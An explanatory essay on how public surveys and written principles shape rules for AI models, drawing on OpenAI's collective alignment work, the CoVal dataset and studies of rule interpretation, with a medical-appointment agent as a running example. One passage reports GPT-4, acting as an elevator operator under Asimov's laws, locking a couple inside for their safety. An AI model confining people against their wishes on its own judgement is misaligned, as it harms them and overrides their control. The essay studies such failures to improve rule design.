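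Agreement was high for principles on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But a ranking alone doesn't show what a rule-writer should change. A person may have ranked a reply first because it was cautious, brief or friendly, and each reason would support a different rule.

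### Asking people for their criteria

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used another part of the same study to find out why people preferred some replies to others. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a good reply avoids this) to 10 (a good reply does this). They could also write and rate their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt.

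Many of those criteria represent one person's view, because participants did not see what others had written. The researchers weight each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An average rating of 4 from 16 people therefore gives a weight of 8, while a rating of 10 from one person gives a weight of 10. The researchers do not claim this formula is the best, and they published the ratings so that others could try other formulas.

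In a test of the criteria, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. Individual preferences are harder to predict because raters disagree with each other. If 70 percent of people prefer one reply, even a perfect prediction of the majority is wrong for the other 30 percent.

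Hitzig and colleagues show the agreement between raters as a line on a chart and do not state the number, but the other results allow a rough estimate. Suppose the crowd's favourite in every pair had the same share of support, m. A score that picks the favourite 75 percent of the time would match individual raters this often:

0.75 × m + 0.25 × (1 − m)

Setting this equal to 60 percent gives an m of 70 percent, so two randomly chosen raters would agree about 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Real majorities vary in size, so the true figure will differ. Low agreement would be unsurprising because the researchers chose prompts on which people's values were likely to conflict.

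### How a short list hides conflict

Hitzig and colleagues also released a shorter version of the dataset, CoVal-core. An AI model, with human review, merged similar criteria and kept up to four highly rated, mutually compatible ones per prompt. About 95 percent of prompts ended up with four.

For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. Neither is among the final four criteria, which are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Someone who reads only those four would not know that participants disagreed about religion.

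This method would hide a conflict over the appointment in the same way. Suppose 60 percent of patients rate "Ask me before paying" at 8 and the other 40 percent rate it at −4, giving an average of 3.2. For "Finish the job without interrupting me", the 40 percent give an 8 and the 60 percent give a −4, so the average is 0.8. Both averages are positive, but the criteria are incompatible, so the method keeps only the one with the higher average. The result looks like a shared wish to approve payments, although 40 percent of patients want the AI to finish without asking.

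Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal this loss. CoVal-core matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76 percent of pairs and the full set matched it on 75 percent, so dropping the conflicting criteria did not reduce accuracy. But a combined ranking mostly reflects what larger groups want, so criteria that matter only to a minority barely improve predictions of it.

The researchers acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views in their sample, and they recommend using the full set to study disagreement. A short list helps in writing a rule that a model can follow, but the writer should also record which popular criteria they dropped and how many people supported each, because those people may need an exception or their own setting.

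### From cases to a general rule

A preference about one case can fit several rules. For example, if most patients want an agent to ask before paying a non-refundable $200 fee, that preference fits every rule in this table.

| Possible rule | Pay a $200 non-refundable fee | Pay a $5 refundable deposit | Send symptoms to a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before spending any money | Ask | Ask | Go ahead |
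| Ask before spending more than $50 | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Ask before any step that is hard to undo | Ask | Go ahead | Ask |
| Ask before contacting or paying anyone | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Asking people about the deposit and the symptoms would show which rule they want, because each rule gives a different pair of answers for those two cases. Surveying more people about the $200 fee would not show this. A pollster who plans to write a rule should therefore first list the likely candidates, then choose cases on which they differ.

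OpenAI tried two ways of generalising from its participants' rankings. In the automated method, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements between people and the ranking model, then proposed changes to the Model Spec. The system kept the changes that brought the ranking model closer to people's choices. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model judged whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed nuances that the automated method missed, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method can handle many more responses.

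Neither method asked participants whether they accepted the resulting rule. OpenAI lists this as a limitation without giving a reason, and says its interpretation may not perfectly match what people meant. It adds that checking this would require asking people about both the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. Asking them seems feasible, since *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour.

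OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants wanted models to be allowed to write more political content tailored to particular people, but staff declined, citing the risk of large-scale individual targeting. They also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults until they had done more research and product development.

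A good reason to review public preferences in this way is that a person who ranks one persuasive letter isn't considering what would happen if a model wrote a million of them. Similarly, a patient may want an agent to hold appointment slots at five clinics without considering what would happen if every patient's agent did that. But review also lets the company decide which preferences count. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

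### Changes since the 2025 study

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the collective alignment study with some clearer wording and other improvements in the September 2025 update to the Model Spec. The same update added two principles for agents. Agents should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including which actions are allowed and what they may cost. They should also limit and disclose side effects, and prefer steps that can be undone.

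These are the changes most relevant to the appointment, but the notes link them to the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and related research rather than to the survey. The participants ranked chatbot replies, so their answers were not direct evidence about how much an agent should spend without asking.

The notes describe further updates in October and December 2025 and in August 2026, on subjects including mental health, teenagers and how models should handle false premises, but do not attribute these changes to public input. *CoVal* appeared in January 2026, but Hitzig and colleagues present it as a research tool and do not propose changes to the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it was still investing in collective alignment and that public feedback had led to many changes since the Model Spec was first released in 2024.

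### From a rule back to cases

An AI model has to apply a company's rules to situations that the rules' writers did not foresee. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) uses three categories from earlier research to explain why this takes judgement. The relevant principles may all support the same choice, they may conflict, or none of them may settle the matter.

Principles can agree, conflict or give no guidance, and all three can happen while an agent books one medical appointment. Suppose the principles are to be helpful and to protect privacy. Both allow the agent to search public listings. They conflict when a clinic asks for the patient's symptoms before offering a slot, and neither helps the agent choose between two equally suitable clinics. Razeghi reports that the principles conflict or give no guidance in a large share of the data used to train models on human preferences,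 so the people or models that label the data make many decisions that the written principles don't settle.

He and colleagues give a more alarming example, in which they told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple tried to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good. Many people would endorse a rule against letting humans come to harm, but few would expect it to justify locking two passengers in an elevator.

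To measure how often interpretations differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. Five AI models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about benefiting humanity, this happened in more than 85 percent.

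The judges were models, so the result does not measure how often people would disagree. Requiring all five to agree is also a demanding test. If each judge independently gave the usual verdict 87 percent of the time, all five would give it in only about half of the conversations (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). But developers use AI models to apply written rules during training, so with this much variation, the choice of model could affect what a rule does in practice.

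### What narrower wording changes

He and colleagues then used AI models to reword five rules that had caused a lot of disagreement. They tested each version on 5,000 conversations with a single AI judge, which they told to interpret the rule in 12 different ways, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement with entropy. If p is the share of interpretations under which a reply complies, the formula is:

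H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all 12 interpretations lead to the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The average would be 0.413 if one of the 12 interpretations led to a different verdict in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in only about 8 percent of conversations. Entropy also fell sharply for the other four rules.

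Some of this improvement may come from rules that require less of the model. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. (The paper's discussion reverses this change, but its list of original and revised rules gives this order.) Most conversations don't involve torture, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether a reply such as a soup recipe opposes it, but they would easily agree that the recipe doesn't promote it.

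The researchers selected revisions that, according to most of their seven human reviewers, did not substantially change the meaning. They warn that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its writer's intentions.

For an agent booking a patient's medical appointment, "Protect the patient's money" is a vague rule, and "Do not pay without approval" is much easier to apply. But the agent could follow the second rule and still recommend the most expensive clinic every time. Narrower wording makes it easier to agree on whether the agent complied, though it may leave out part of what people cared about. A rule-writer can check for such gaps by asking people what the agent might do wrong while still obeying the new rule.

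Another remedy is to keep a rule's wording and specify how to interpret it. He et al. found that giving all five judges the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement, although the best method depended on the rule. A developer could state, for example, that "pay" includes giving card details to a clinic to hold an appointment.

### Choosing the form of a rule

Companies already combine several kinds of rule. OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules that users and developers cannot override, defaults that they can change, lists of considerations for unclear cases, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Lawfare compares the Model Spec to case law because of these examples, and describes Anthropic's constitution as more philosophical, with long explanations of values such as honesty. Public answers can inform either style, but the evidence needed depends on the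 form of the rule.

A broad rule, such as "Act in the patient's interests", is warranted when the agent will face situations that nobody can list in advance and its mistakes are easy to correct. Besides support for the principle, the rule-writer needs agreement on a range of cases, including some where the principle conflicts with something else people value. For example, people could all endorse OpenAI's (2025) commitment to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used while disagreeing about whether an agent may pay a deposit. Leaving out the justification also helps if people accept the same outcomes for different reasons, as Sunstein argued they often do.

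He et al. argue that legislators can write broad standards partly because courts and agencies later clarify them, and that AI companies have few comparable institutions. A company that uses a broad rule should therefore have someone review how its agents apply it and publish the decisions that settle unclear cases.

A list of permitted steps suits a predictable task in which an unexpected action could do serious harm. The evidence for the list has to show that people support the steps together, not only each one separately. A list also goes out of date. If clinics begin to require a referral number, an agent limited to the old list has to stop, even if entering the number would be harmless.

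Asking first by default is most useful when people disagree about a step that mainly affects themselves, or when the step is hard to undo. It lets patients who want control keep it, while others can give permission in advance. The drawbacks are interruptions, delays and the risk Feng and colleagues raised, that users will approve requests without reading them. Asking about everything makes this worse, so by default an agent should ask only about steps where the patient's answer is likely to matter.

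The size of a majority does not determine which form of rule is best. In the invented figures, 85 percent of people reject an agent that pays without asking. A default is enough to respect that view, because the money belongs to the patient and the other 15 percent can change the setting. If 85 percent rejected an agent that exaggerates symptoms to get an earlier slot, a ban would make more sense, since the patient's permission would not help the person who loses the slot.

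### A rule for the appointment

A rule based on the invented figures might read:

> When a patient asks an agent to arrange an appointment, the agent may search for clinics, check times against the patient's diary and draft a summary of the symptoms. It must ask before sending health information to anyone, choosing a clinic, confirming a booking or paying, unless the patient has already given permission. When it asks, it must give the relevant details, including the full cost and any cancellation terms. It may take other steps without asking only if they are free, reveal nothing private and are easy to undo. It must never give a clinic false information.

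The rule's opening list covers the three popular parts, which at least half of the public would accept together. People who support an agent that summarises symptoms might not let it send the summary to strangers, so the rule treats sending as a separate step. The agent must ask before choosing a clinic or paying because support for delegating those parts is low. The figures don't cover the last two sentences of the rule, which a pollster would need to test.

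The pollster should also look for cases where the rule gives an awkward result. Suppose an appointment slot opens three weeks earlier than any other, but it will be gone in ten minutes and the patient is asleep. Under this rule, the agent loses the slot. An exception for bookings with free cancellation would let the agent take it, but would also let agents hold slots that other patients need.

Another difficult case arises when a patient tells the agent to "just book the first one you find". That sounds like permission to choose a clinic and confirm the booking, but it is unclear whether it covers a $200 fee. The developer could settle this with an example in which the agent finds a slot, tells the patient about the fee and waits for an answer. OpenAI uses its examples this way, often choosing requests close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable replies.

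An AI model may break even a clear rule. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the parts of the Model Spec that concern text conversations. An AI model graded the replies, and compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The published prompts also exclude agents, which OpenAI tests separately.

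Small failure rates matter more when a task has several steps. If an agent complied with each of the four requirements to ask 89 percent of the time, and its failures were independent, it would comply with all four in only 63 percent of appointments (0.89⁴). For payments, the developer could avoid relying on the model's compliance by building a payment system that releases money only after the patient presses a button.

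Before adopting the rule, the developer should show it to a new sample of the public, along with what the agent would do about the early slot and the unclear instruction. Some people may accept the rule but reject one of its results. The developer can then ask them whether they would rather change the rule or accept the result. The original survey, which covered five separate steps, could not have included this question.
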